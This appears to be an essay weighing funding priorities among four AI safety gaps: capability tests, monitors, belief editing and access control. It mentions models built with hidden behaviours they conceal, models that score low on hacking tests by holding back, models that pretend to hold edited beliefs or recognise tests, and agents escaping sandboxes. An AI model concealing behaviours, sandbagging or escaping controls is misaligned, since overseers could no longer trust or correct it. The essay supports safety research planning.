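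When Marks wrote this, he knew of only one good model for open-ended audits. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues have since built 56 (*AuditBench*, 2026). Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and doesn't disclose it when asked. The team also built an auditing agent that can use different sets of tools, so researchers can now make the comparison Marks described.

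Richard Ngo, the main critic of the proposal, argues that the greatest scientific advances come from new ways of understanding a subject, which nobody can score against the old ones. For example, nobody could have listed in advance the problems that Darwin's theory would solve. Ngo also thinks alignment is a problem partly because machine learning researchers chase scores instead of seeking deep explanations of how AI systems think.

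Marks replies that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to prove that an insight is real. He accepts that a bad score is worse than none, and that the important problems may shift when the science changes.

Both have a point, but Marks's method is more useful for choosing between tools than Ngo's objection suggests, because a company deciding whether to buy a monitor doesn't need a new theory of machine minds. The greater danger is that a tool's score could rise for the wrong reason. Karvonen and colleagues found that tools which help with planted faults didn't help explain natural ones, so a tool could do well on AuditBench and fail on a real model. Marks foresaw this and suggested also testing auditors on released models whose faults users had already discovered, such as the version of GPT-4o that flattered people too much.

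Prioritising gaps where progress can be scored favours work on monitors, because researchers can measure their recall and false positives. Tests of hacking ability are also easy to score, but a model may score low only because it held back. Access control falls in between, because a team of attackers can count the ways it got in but not the ways it missed. Belief editing suits this approach least, since a model that only pretends to hold the new belief can get a perfect score. The approach would leave that gap open unless someone first designed a better test.

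### Leaving companies to build what they would build anyway

A funder outside the AI companies also has to ask what would happen without its money. If a tool has a value *V*, and *q* is the probability that a company would build it just as soon anyway, the funder adds:

*V* × (1 − *q*)

Suppose a better monitor is worth 10 units and a company has an 80% chance of building it without outside funding. An outside funder who pays for it adds an expected 2 units. Paying for a belief-editing tool worth 4 units, with a 20% chance of getting built anyway, adds 3.2. The belief-editing tool is therefore the better choice for the funder, although the company should still build the monitor.

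OpenAI extended its monitoring within a few months of the July break-in, which suggests that outsiders don't need to pay for ordinary monitors. They might do more good by paying for independent attacks on those monitors, which a company has less reason to want, and for tests for hidden abilities. O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers may have an incentive to understate what a model can do to meet regulatory standards, so developers may spend too little on these tests.

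Companies will probably build ordinary access control for their agents, because customers want it and an agent that deletes a database hurts business. They may not build protection against foreign intelligence services on their own. Gekker and colleagues argue that AI companies face threats from states that no single company can deal with, and that governments may have to pay for security measures companies can't justify commercially. Belief editing is the most neglected of the four gaps because it has few obvious customers, but that is a good reason to fund it only if it might work.

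### The four gaps side by side

None of these sources compares the four gaps directly, so the placings below are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Method | Capability tests | Monitors | Belief editing | Access control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 survey, $10 million over two years | High | High | Low | Low |
| 2025 survey, importance alone | High | High | Low | Highest |
| Worst threats first | Middle | High | Low | High |
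| What other tools depend on | High | Middle | Low, unless it works very well | High |
| Progress that researchers can score | Middle | High | Low | Middle |
| What companies won't build | High for hidden abilities | Low, except for outside testing | High | Low, except against states |

Monitors rank high under nearly every method except the one based on what companies would do anyway. Access control's ranking changes the most, mainly because the original survey's questions were about a small budget. These differences partly reflect who is choosing. A company that already runs thousands of agents should start with the worst threats and the weakest part of its own safety case. A small charity should give much more weight to how neglected a gap is, while a government can fund the slow, expensive work that scored badly in 2025.

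### Does AI make the old ratings obsolete?

The respondents in 2025 estimated what people could do with $10 million, but AI now does much of that work. The change is clearest in formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program can't fail in certain ways.

In December 2025, Kleppmann forecast in *Prediction* that AI would make these proofs much cheaper. AI often makes things up, but a small, trusted program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the AI can try again. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an earlier stage, when Claude Code could complete many complicated steps by itself but still needed a person to manage the project.

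In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. People needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. These figures don't give a precise speed-up, because the seL4 team proved far more about its program. One of the new proofs shows only that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. Still, work that few had the resources to do before is now possible for ordinary software.

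That affects access control in particular. The survey's description of it included small interfaces that people could formally verify, and the effort of verifying them was presumably one reason for its low tractability rating. If that rating rose by one point, from 2.75 to 3.75, access control's score would rise from 13.06 to 17.81 and its rank from 44th to 11th. But a proof shows only that the software follows its rules, not whether a company gave the agent too many permissions, and proving things about an AI model itself remains much harder.

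AI also helps with some alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI systems propose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the failures and largely preserved the models' other abilities. Public benchmarks could already measure all ten failures, so the AI could check whether an idea had worked. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* warns that judging AI-written research is a problem even when the AI isn't working against people. AI therefore seems likely to widen the gap in progress between problems that have a good measure of success and those that don't.

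The leading companies still need people for most work. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute. The company had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although its chief has since called the use of AI to build newer AI a major factor in recent gains.

The part of a job that people still do limits how much AI can speed it up. If people have to do a share *h* of the work, and AI does the rest *k* times faster, the whole job gets faster by:

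1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *k*)

If AI works 20 times faster than people, a project where people do 10% of the work would finish about 7 times faster, while one where they do half would finish less than twice as fast. Google DeepMind's 88% is a share of code changes, not of working time, so it can't be used directly in this calculation. A person might need two minutes to steer one change and two days to steer another.

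The four gaps need very different amounts of human work. Securing software may need relatively little once someone has decided what the agent should be allowed to do. Monitoring is similar because AI can invent harmful actions and test whether a monitor detects them, but people still have to check that the examples resemble real sabotage. In belief editing, AI already writes the documents, and the difficult part is finding out what the model believes.

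Better AI can also make a tool harder to build. For example, hidden abilities are harder to detect in models that recognise tests. If this lowered the tractability score for detecting hidden abilities by one point, the area would fall from sixth to 33rd in the survey, even though it would be at least as important as before. More capable agents are also better at breaking out of sandboxes, so access control may be harder than the new proofs suggest.

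The 2025 importance ratings are probably less outdated than the tractability ratings. A funder could update the tractability ratings by spending $100,000, or 1% of the survey's imagined budget, on AI-assisted work on each of the four gaps. Reviewers who didn't know how each team had worked could then try to break the results. The trial would cost $400,000 plus the reviewers' time, and it would show for which gaps extra money now produces results that the reviewers can't break.
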